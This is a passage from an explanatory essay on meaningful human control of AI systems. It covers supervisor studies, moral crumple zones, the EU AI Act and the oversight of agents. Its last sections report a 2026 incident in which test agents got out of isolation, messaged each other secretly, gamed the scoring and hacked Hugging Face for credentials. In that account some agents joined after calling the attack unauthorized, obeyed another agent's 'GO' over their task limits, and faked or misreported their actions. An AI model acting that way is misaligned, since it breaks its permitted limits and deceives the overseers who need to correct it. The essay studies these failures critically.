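The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether more control over a machine is always better, even for the person who has it. People usually value control over AI as a means to safety, but some kinds of control seem good in themselves, especially self-control, which many philosophers have treated as part of virtue or dignity. Other kinds seem bad in themselves, especially one person's control over another.

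According to Nyholm, people can see some AI systems as extensions of themselves, and controlling such a system is then a form of self-control. The same can be true of organisations. A hospital that keeps its diagnostic program under control shows a kind of collective self-discipline. A hospital that fails to control it is at fault even if no patient is harmed.

Controlling a robot that looks and behaves like a person raises a different problem. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks that they can represent people, so wanting complete control over a humanlike one symbolises the wrongful wish to own or rule another person. Yet leaving such a robot uncontrolled may be dangerous. He concludes that engineers should avoid giving robots a human form unless they have a strong reason, which therapy for autistic children may provide.

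One of two objections in a published reply to Nyholm is that people neither want nor should want complete control, which would remove most of the benefit of using AI. They want considerable control, enough for their situation. Even a jealous man who tries to control whom his girlfriend meets, for example, doesn't try to control how often she blinks.

The other objection is that considerable control over another person is often acceptable and sometimes a duty. A parent has to keep a small child off the road, and the head of a research project has to make sure the team does the work it promised. The limits of such control depend on the role. An employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion. If controlling a real person can be proper within such limits, controlling a robot that merely resembles one can't be wrong just because of what it represents.

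This reply doesn't fully answer Nyholm's worry, since a man could still treat a lifelike robot in a way that resembles abuse more than management. But it shifts the question from how much control someone has to who has it and what it is for. An employer may check her employee's work, but she has no right to choose his friends, and getting better at choosing them wouldn't give her that right.

### To whom, to what degree and for what purpose

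The statement "this system is under human control" is incomplete. A complete statement has the form "group G controls system S to degree D for purpose P". G is a particular person, an organisation or a set of people with some way of acting together. P is the result they are trying to achieve, and D is how well they can achieve it.

Nyholm's account suggests that a group's degree of control depends on how far the system follows the group's wishes or values, how well the group understands the system, whether it can monitor the system, how often and how precisely it can intervene, and whether it can change or stop the system. Control is also more robust if it holds in a wider range of conditions. Different people may have these abilities. For example, the software company's engineers may understand the program while only the agency's managers can stop it.

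Suppose the agency's program runs without an audit, and claimants hear about a flag only when their money stops. The answers might then look like this:

| Group | Purpose | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | decide who is entitled to benefits | high over the rules, low over how the program applies them |
| Managers | keep the number of suspensions within a limit | high, because they can move the cut-off and see the total |
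| Managers | keep money flowing to people who are entitled to it | low, because they don't know which suspensions were mistakes |
| Caseworker | reject mistaken flags | low, because she has two minutes for each |
| Claimants | keep payments they are entitled to | very low, because they can't object in time |

The managers appear twice because the same people can control a system well for one purpose and badly for another. The table also lets people make specific requests. A claimant who asks for "more human control" may get another manager, but if she asks for claimants to have more control over wrongful suspensions, the agency has to consider telling them before a suspension and waiting for their answer.

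Not every group needs a high degree of control for every purpose. Claimants don't need to be able to move the cut-off, for example, and legislators shouldn't decide individual cases. How much control a group has for each purpose should depend on its grounds for having control and on what could happen without it. Some person or organisation must also answer for how the whole arrangement works.

### Can the powerful simply name themselves?

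One danger of defining control relative to a group is that people who already have power will name themselves as the group. A government's secret police could say, perhaps truthfully, that its surveillance program is under a very high degree of meaningful control relative to the secret police and for the purpose of finding dissidents. The benefits agency could do a milder version of this by naming its managers and leaving out the claimants.

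One answer is that controlling a system doesn't justify having that control. The unlawful commander also controlled her weapon. The members of a group can claim to be the *relevant* people only if they have a reason other than the power they already hold, and can give that reason to the people they left out. The secret police have causal reach and perhaps technical competence. But causal reach gives them duties rather than a right to rule, and knowing how to find dissidents doesn't entitle them to decide whether to look for them. The dissidents, who have the most to lose, have no means of objecting.

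This is stronger than asking everyone to be fair, because it can lead to a procedure. Whoever deploys a system could publish which groups control it, for which purposes and on what grounds. Anyone the system might harm could challenge that list before a body that the deployer doesn't appoint. Claimants could argue, for example, that seasonal workers receive most of the wrong flags and should have a say in how the agency checks flags.

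The procedure will work only where such a body exists and the deployer has to obey it. The secret police will not submit their list to anyone, so their victims gain little from a better definition. It does, however, deprive the police of the argument that the program must be acceptable because humans control it.

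## Do people who are put in charge of a system have control in practice?

When an organisation says that humans control its automated system, it often means only that it has appointed someone to supervise the system. A carmaker tells the driver to watch the road, an army has an officer approve each target, and a benefits agency has a caseworker confirm each case the system flags. Experiments can partly show whether these supervisors can catch a machine's mistakes.

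Some people in charge of a system clearly have control of it. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviews work on defence, driving and medicine, and notes that surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon, who can override them at any moment. The surgeon is performing the operation throughout, so she knows what is happening when something goes wrong, whereas a driver who has been reading email in an automated car first has to work out what is happening.

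### Taking back the wheel

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long people need to take in the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going compared with their own. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

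A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres in ten seconds. If it hands back control five seconds before an obstacle, the driver may have her hands on the wheel in time but not know whether the next lane is free. She may need even longer than the viewers did, because they were watching the road from the start of each clip. But she can brake without knowing where every other car is.

With a request to take over, the driver at least knows she has to act. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake without detecting it and gives no warning, as in the 2016 crash with the white truck.

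### Accepting bad advice

A supervisor with plenty of time may still follow a machine when she has good evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested for it among 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted 50 breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI program. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

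The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but were still right less than half the time.

These were trained people with the X-ray in front of them. The benefits caseworker is in a worse position, because she has two minutes and sees mostly the same figures the program used. If an employer reported the wrong income, the program will use that figure and the caseworker will see the same one.

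### Measuring the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much a supervisor actually contributes to an outcome. Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility, which differs from blame and from the duties in the supervisor's job description.

Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. For an outcome Z that can take several values z, each with probability p(z), the entropy is:

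H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

The human share of responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y<sub>1</sub> … Y<sub>m</sub>, Y<sub>a</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine carry out. Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>m</sub> are the pieces of information the machine gathers, Y<sub>a</sub> is its analysis of them, and Y<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows the information, the analysis and the selected action. Under the model's assumption that nothing else in the system adds noise, all of this uncertainty comes from the person.

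The person scores 1 if the outcome doesn't depend at all on the machine, and 0 if the machine's variables completely determine it.

Suppose the caseworker confirms every flag. Of the month's 10,000 claims, the program flags 300, and all 300 payments stop. Before anyone knows what the program did, the uncertainty about whether a given payment will stop is about 0.19 bits. Once someone knows which claims the program flagged, no uncertainty remains. The caseworker's share is 0 divided by 0.19, which is zero, although no payment could stop without her approval. (The calculation has to include all 10,000 claims. Among the 300 flagged claims alone, every payment stops, so the formula would give 0 divided by 0.)

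Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an officer who also has some information of her own decides whether to fire. Her share depended mainly on how well she could tell targets from other objects compared with the machine, an ability they measured by a standard quantity called sensitivity. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice hers, her share fell below 20 per cent, even though she always made the final decision.

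This result does not depend on laziness or automation bias, because the officer in the model is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. She would usually follow a machine that is much better than she is. She would follow it less if its designers had different priorities, for example if they minded missing a target much more than she did. The model does not include time, so her share would be the same whether the weapon waited for her approval or fired unless she stopped it. In practice, this difference may matter a lot to an officer who has three seconds to object.

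### Rectangles in a factory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In one, 60 students acted as quality inspectors and had to reject defective rectangles shown on a screen. The defective ones were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed whether an automatic classifier had judged the rectangle defective.

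Half the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one. Each student used an accurate classifier, which was right 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69 per cent of the time. With each, they practised on 50 rectangles and then judged 50 more for points. The researchers calculated each student's share from her decisions.

| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
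|---|---|---|---|
| hard | poor | 69% | 77% |
| hard | accurate | 12% | 46% |
| easy | poor | 87% | 85% |
| easy | accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students who most needed the classifier's help used it too little. With the hard task and the accurate classifier, they contributed nearly four times the model's recommended level, which made their decisions worse. Their results correspond to being right about 84 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always following the classifier's light.

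In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two accurate classifiers. One was set to match the students' priorities, and the other was set to miss very few defects, which meant it raised many false alarms. The students' share was 43 per cent with the first, where the model predicted 12, and 85 per cent with the second, where it predicted 73. As predicted, the students relied much less on the classifier whose priorities differed from theirs.

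Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because it comes from only six averages and shows that the two sets of shares rise and fall together, not that they are equal. A designer who relied on the model would correctly predict which arrangement gives a supervisor the smallest share, but might expect a share of 12 per cent and find that it was 46 per cent.

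Unlike the radiologists, who trusted bad suggestions too much, the students trusted a good machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. The students saw after every rectangle whether they had been right, which gave them some basis for judging their own skill, but many still overestimated it. Both groups had trouble telling when to trust the machine, and a supervisor needs to know this to correct its mistakes without adding her own.

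### What the score leaves out

A higher human share is not necessarily better. If the caseworker finds and rejects exactly the 30 wrong flags, her share is about 8 per cent, calculated using only whether the program flagged each claim. Her share is also about 8 per cent if she rejects 30 flags at random, although she then restores money to about 27 people who should not get it and about three who should. If she decides every flag by tossing a coin, her share rises to about 27 per cent.

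The formula gives these results because it measures only how far her decisions differ from the program's, not why they differ. She might reject a flag because the claimant was in hospital or because she likes the claimant's name. The score therefore cannot show whether the system tracks the relevant reasons.

The score also doesn't show whether a caseworker understands the program. One who knows that the program is often wrong about seasonal workers may have the same score as one who has never heard of the problem. Having the authority to reject flags doesn't by itself affect the score, so a caseworker who agrees with every flag after careful thought scores zero, just like one whose manager has forbidden her to reject any.

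The model still has a limited use. If an agency claims that its staff review every decision, but their share over a year is close to zero, then either the program is almost never wrong or the review has little effect, and an audit can show which.

### Four properties and a benefits office

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists four properties, which include understanding, authority and reasons. The team wanted to turn tracking and tracing into requirements that developers could work with. One of their examples is a program that scores recorded job interviews. As with the benefits program, a person can sign off the results without examining them.

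Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask developers to state the situations in which a system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and to keep it within those limits. They call these situations a moral operational design domain. A hammer can injure someone, but it shouldn't be used for that. Similarly, the benefits program can process a late form from someone in hospital, but the agency might decide that a caseworker with time to telephone should handle such a claim. They admit that the boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and no one can measure everything that matters.

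People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and each other's abilities. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may have different ideas of what makes someone competent, and the program may apply yet another standard. At the agency, a flag may mean only that two figures don't match, while the caseworker takes it to mean that the claimant is probably cheating. The agency would have to tell the caseworker what a flag means and how often it is wrong. The engineers would have to design the program for a reviewer who gets tired and has ten hours a month.

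Another property is that the relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt Flemisch and colleagues' rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off a program's hiring recommendations has the final authority but not the ability. Similarly, the caseworker may reject any flag but can't investigate one in two minutes. The agency could give her more time and a telephone, or stop holding her responsible for mistakes she can't find.

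Finally, the system's actions need explicit links to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. When managers move the cut-off score, they should realise that they are deciding who loses money. When a claimant later complains, the agency should be able to find out who set the cut-off, who approved the program for seasonal workers and what they knew. The agency would need a record of these decisions, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say this may go beyond the original tracing condition.

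If the agency had all four properties, its caseworker would be much better able to correct mistakes. But the team didn't specify how many minutes are enough or how well she must understand the program, and it arrived at the list by discussion, not by experiment. Someone still has to test whether people working with a particular system have the control its design is meant to give them.

### Steering around a motorcyclist

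*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 drivers did in a driving simulator in Delft with what they felt. The drivers were students and researchers at the university there, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

The drivers travelled along a country road, overtaking slower vehicles while traffic came the other way. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and had no pedals for the drivers to use, so they could only steer. After one trip without automation, each driver made eight trips of under two minutes with it.

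In four of these trips, the driver and the car shared control, so both could turn the wheel at the same time and each could sense the other's force. In the other four, they traded control. The car stopped steering if the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and gradually resumed after she had let go for more than a second. On every automated trip, the car at some point failed without alerting the driver and steered towards a motorcyclist, whom it would hit unless she intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might make dangerous mistakes.

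After each trip, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. Some statements were about whether the driver and the car had compatible pictures of the task: whether the car had understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver had understood the car, and whether the two had worked together. Others were about whether the drivers had enough control and felt responsible. The statements came from the list of four properties, and so indirectly from tracking and tracing.

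Under shared control, drivers responded to the failure sooner, used less peak force, and kept a larger time margin before a collision with the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often. Their ratings suggested that they felt more in control, understood the car better and cooperated with it more. George and colleagues treat the differences in ratings as leads for further research because they had not predicted them.

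Their attempt to link behaviour to feelings was less successful. The data confirmed one of 15 predicted links: the more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. The car followed a path recorded in advance and had no understanding of any driver, so a car that merely resisted less would have seemed more understanding.

Drivers felt more in control on trips when they reacted later to the failure, which clearly contradicted the predictions. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. If so, a driver could feel most in control just after nearly hitting someone. Another possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent, but this doesn't fit the finding that drivers under shared control both felt more in control and reacted faster.

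The sample was small and similar in age and background, nobody was in real danger, and each complicated idea was measured with a single question. The automation also failed on every automated trip, far more often than most drivers will experience on the road, so the experiment can't show how alert they would be after a year without a failure. George and colleagues asked whether drivers felt responsible, but not whether anyone could later trace a crash to the right people, and they left out designers and regulators. They acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't prove that a driver is in control, and their result about late reactions is a good reason to take this warning seriously.

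### Moral crumple zones

The drivers in Delft felt highly responsible under both arrangements. Hearing beforehand that they would have to intervene seems to have been enough to make them accept responsibility, even though the car's design could make intervening difficult. An organisation can therefore make people feel responsible without giving them more control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the organisation behind it. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to do so.

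In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its program never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly at fault. American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Only the driver went to court, although Uber had relied on her to do something that people are known to do badly.

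Unlike a responsibility gap, a moral crumple zone leaves somebody to blame, but that person answers for more than she could control, while others answer for less than they should. If the agency disciplines its caseworker for the 30 wrong flags a month, claimants may believe it has dealt with the problem, even though there will be about 30 more the next month.

### Does the work weaken moral judgment?

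The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the problem is more fundamental than unfair blame. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she argues that working with AI weapons weakens the moral agency that human control requires. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, and she thinks three features of working with these weapons make the theory's conditions hard to meet.

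One reason people in charge of a system may lack control in practice is how they think when they use computers. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes slow deliberation from the quick, automatic reasoning that people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they ignore doubts and missing evidence, and they tend to reason this way when a computer offers them an answer. Someone choosing from a list of suggested targets may therefore never ask whether the list should exist.

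The operator also doesn't know enough about where the machine's answer comes from. If a human commander gave an order that put dark-skinned people at greater risk, an officer who knew the commander's prejudices might recognise the problem and object. A program trained on unbalanced data may have the same effect without giving the operator any such clue. She might learn a machine's weaknesses through experience, but engineers keep updating its software, so what she learned last month may no longer be true.

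Speed is the third obstacle. Schwarz cites the American army's ATLAS project, which aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than people can by hand. Armies buy such systems to save time, but moral deliberation is slow. Schwarz fears that soldiers who get used to choosing quickly among recommendations will lose the ability to make hard moral decisions. She doubts that an operator can have enough control under these conditions for the decision to be morally meaningful, though she still thinks the demand for meaningful human control is a useful legal safeguard.

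Schwarz's argument explains why putting a conscientious officer at the console may not be enough, but the evidence doesn't support all of it. She says the imbalance between people and AI invariably favours the machine's decisions, yet the students in Douer and Meyer's study resisted a machine they should have followed. She also cites no study that tracks whether soldiers' moral judgment gets worse over time. And some of the pressure to act quickly comes from choices that people could make differently. An army can wait if it judges that a target in a building will still be there in an hour, and a benefits agency has even less reason to hurry.

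### What European law expects of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
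- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a stop.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so the article would apply to a program like the agency's. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

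Article 14 covers the human supervisor's understanding and authority as well as their presence, and it mentions automation bias, which many rules about human review omit. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency could hardly claim to comply if its caseworker had never seen the program's error rates.

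The duty about automation bias is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. A developer can warn a radiologist that she may rely too much on the program, but being aware of a tendency doesn't remove it. A general warning to be sceptical could also make her trust the program too little, as the students did. She needs to know when to doubt it, which requires independent evidence, such as her own reading of the X-ray before she sees the program's suggestion.

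The power to override a system is likewise of little use to someone who can't tell when she should use it. The caseworker has had a button for rejecting flags all along. The Act sets no minimum time per decision and no proportion of mistakes that a supervisor must catch, and it would be hard to choose one figure for hospitals, border posts and benefits offices. But an agency can measure how many mistakes its own supervisors catch. It could mix 20 invented claims with known errors into each month's flags, without telling the caseworker which they are, and count how many she rejects. If she catches two, she doesn't have control in practice, and the agency should change the job before it blames her for missing the other 18.

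## Can people control AI agents that choose their own steps?

The benefits caseworker sees every flag before anyone loses money, even if she has only two minutes for each. Suppose the agency replaces its program with an AI agent, gives it access to records and email, and tells it to reduce overpayments. The agent might compare bank records, write to employers or ask claimants for documents. It might also find that people who get confusing letters tend to give up their claims, which reduces overpayments too. It could then write confusing letters without anyone telling it to or approving each one.

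The old program could only flag a claim or leave it alone, so the managers could consider both possibilities in advance. The agent can do anything its tools allow, in any order. If it picks one of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. It may also take several steps while a person reads about one.

An organisation can run thousands of copies of the same agent, which turns small risks into large ones. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. With 30,000 copies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup>, or about 95 per cent. This assumes the copies act independently. If they can exchange messages, one that finds a loophole can pass it to the rest, and tests of single agents may reveal little about what a thousand will do together.

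### The secretary and the students

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot oversee AI agents that choose their own steps only by reacting to what the agents do. Its example is a research group head whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she gains little from having an agent. If she reviews its work in bulk from time to time, she may notice a harmful pattern only after the harm is done.

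Over a week, the agent turns down many meetings, each for a good reason such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But most of the people it refuses are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, which is visible only across many refusals. The agent follows the near reasons for each refusal but misses a distant one, her commitment to supervising students.

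Baum and colleagues accept the tracking condition but say that it leaves open which people's reasons a system should follow, and which of their reasons. Those reasons are also harder to pass on to an AI agent than to a human assistant. A human assistant learns what matters to her employer through training and conversation, and the employer can ask whether she understands why something is important. An AI agent lacks this workplace experience, and a conversation may not change how it behaves next time. Somebody therefore has to set out the distant reasons before the agent starts.

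They call the result a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a person. The head of the group might let the agent decline invitations from strangers but forbid it to send out unpublished manuscripts. She might also tell it to give students priority over journalists, and to ask her before it refuses a student a second time.

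The agenda doesn't have to be complete. After a week, she compares what the agent did with what she wrote, realises she never mentioned students, and revises the agenda. For this to work, engineers have to meet three requirements. The agenda must be able to express reasons that have exceptions, which a flat list of rules can't do. She must be able to check many actions against it in the time she has. Her changes must also take effect quickly and reliably.

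The proposal also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that if moral reasons are the same for everyone, nobody can tell whose reasons a system follows. The agenda contains the reasons that come from the group head's role, such as her duty to these particular students. This works well for one supervisor, but if two people supervise the same students, their roles give them the same reasons, and an agent that follows one person's reasons also follows the other's. To distinguish the two supervisors, someone would have to ask who wrote the agenda and who could change it, which brings back the tracing condition.

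### Answering for harm nobody foresaw

Suppose the agenda was sound and its author had reviewed it carefully, but the agent still reveals a colleague's confidential draft in a way that nobody could have expected. Baum and colleagues hold that she owes the colleague an answer because she had a chance to take precautions against disclosures in general, even though she couldn't have prevented this one. They call this strict moral answerability because it holds whether or not she was at fault. She is not to blame if she can justify or excuse what happened.

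The company that built the agent may also owe a full answer. One party's responsibility of this kind does not reduce anyone else's. Baum and colleagues therefore expect to find too many responsible parties more often than too few, and they consider having too many the easier problem.

But the fact that someone must answer for what an agent does doesn't show that anyone controlled it, and neither does legal liability without fault. Whether the head of the group has control depends on whether her agent follows the agenda, and the evidence is discouraging. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, who found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Baum and colleagues conclude that present systems don't seem to meet their requirements, and that people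 should postpone high-risk uses until the systems do.

They also acknowledge that an organisation could write a thoughtful agenda, hold monthly reviews and change nothing. Even an honest supervisor needs time to study what the agent did, and an employer who bought the agent to save time may not give her that time.

Supervisors also can't safely rely on learning from mistakes when an agent can cause harm that nobody can undo. The head of the group can apologise to her students and try again next week, but the agent's supervisor can't wait for a disaster to learn what the agenda left out.

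### Supervising or working together

Baum and colleagues build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues shift most of the supervisor's work to planning and learning, because people are worst at monitoring.

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task and adjust to each other as they work. Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo have compared teaming with human supervision for AI systems built on large general-purpose models. They argue that control over such systems is better understood as a product of collaboration than of human supervision alone.

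The secretary agent could work under supervision or as part of a team. Under supervision, the head of the group sets its limits on Monday and reads its record on Friday. In a team, the agent might tell her on Tuesday that a student needs an hour and that the only hour she could offer is one she promised a journalist, which gives her time to resolve the conflict. The Delft driving experiment gives some support to the team approach, since drivers who steered together with the car reacted sooner to its mistakes than drivers who took turns with it.

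But the drivers in Delft each had only one car, and nobody can be an attentive teammate to a thousand agents. If the agents mostly consult one another, the person is no longer part of the team. Teaming can also hide who decided what. If an agent proposes every option and a person picks the first one, they have collaborated, but the agent did most of the judging. The person's control still depends on whether they can set the purpose, reject the options and stop the work.

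### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described what happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

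The test measured how well AI models can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials and copied private code.

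Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

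### Did people influence the agents?

OpenAI had a great deal of influence over what the agents did. It chose the test, allowed some agents far more computation than its customers can use, and left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. Its researchers also found, when they reviewed the main model's training afterwards, that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is consistent with its influence, since people can shape what a system does without directing it.

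OpenAI could also stop the agents, and it did so once it understood what was happening. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was going on. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its own network.

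### Could they have predicted the range of outcomes?

Nobody at OpenAI needed to foresee which company the agents would attack or how. The bounded prediction that mattered was that the agents would stay isolated, and OpenAI had evidence against it before the attack began:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the same test and learned that agents were leaving one another messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
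- On 5 July, after a service that the agents used had failed, staff found that somebody had taken it over. They shut it down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In OpenAI's defence, its staff had blocked the escape routes they knew about, and the agents then got out through flaws nobody had known existed. This explains why OpenAI didn't foresee the route, but it is a weaker excuse for relying on the isolation, which agents had already got past in more than one way.

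The test's purpose also made the prediction harder. OpenAI ran the test to find out the most its models could do, so it could not safely assume that they were too weak to escape.

### Whose reasons did the agents follow?

OpenAI wanted an accurate measure of what its models could do. METR found that the instructions told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that other methods would fail. The agents pursued a passing score instead. In most tests, a passing score is a sign of ability, but on an impossible task it isn't, because an agent can pass only by cheating.

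The marking scheme may have made this worse. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it said it could not do the task or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune. An agent with an impossible task could not get a worse mark by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour.

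Many agents gave a good reason not to join the attack and then joined it anyway. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused because the task did not cover harm to real systems, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part. But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

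Whether a system tracks reasons depends on what it would do if they were different, so mentioning a reason isn't enough. A message from another agent with no authority influenced the agent that resumed more than the limits of its task did. Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure, since the boundary existed and the agents crossed it. But their account covers only cases in which one person oversees agents in a clear setting. It excludes organisations acting as supervisors and agents that negotiate with one another, and this incident involved both.

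However, when OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it provides to customers, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials. People could have made the agents respond much better to the relevant human reasons during the July test, but they had not taken these steps.

### Who understood enough to answer for it?

The team that saw the messages in May and the staff who traced the alarm in June each knew something important. The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July had more authority, but OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to them. Knowledge and responsibility were divided in the same way between the software company's engineers and the benefits caseworker, but here the division was within a single company.

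OpenAI therefore had a control gap, but a responsibility gap is harder to argue for. Its staff could have found out what the agents were doing, and some partly had. The company has also answered for the incident as an organisation. It published its account, wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

Even afterwards, it was hard to find out what had happened. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had been deceptive. In about 7 per cent of the records,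 agents had faked some of their apparent actions, though METR found only small trials of the technique.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and agreed with METR on seven questions for it to answer. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report notes. The report is the best outside account available of how the agents behaved, but it can't establish how well OpenAI supervised them.

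A court may examine whether people can control AI agents that choose their own steps, because California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger figure counts alleged losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

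### What people lose when they lose control

Whether OpenAI lost control 80 times depends on what counts as control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writers who warn about losing control for never defining it. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable but not bound to happen anyway. An astronomer whose goal is for a predicted eclipse to occur therefore does not control the eclipse, because it would happen regardless.

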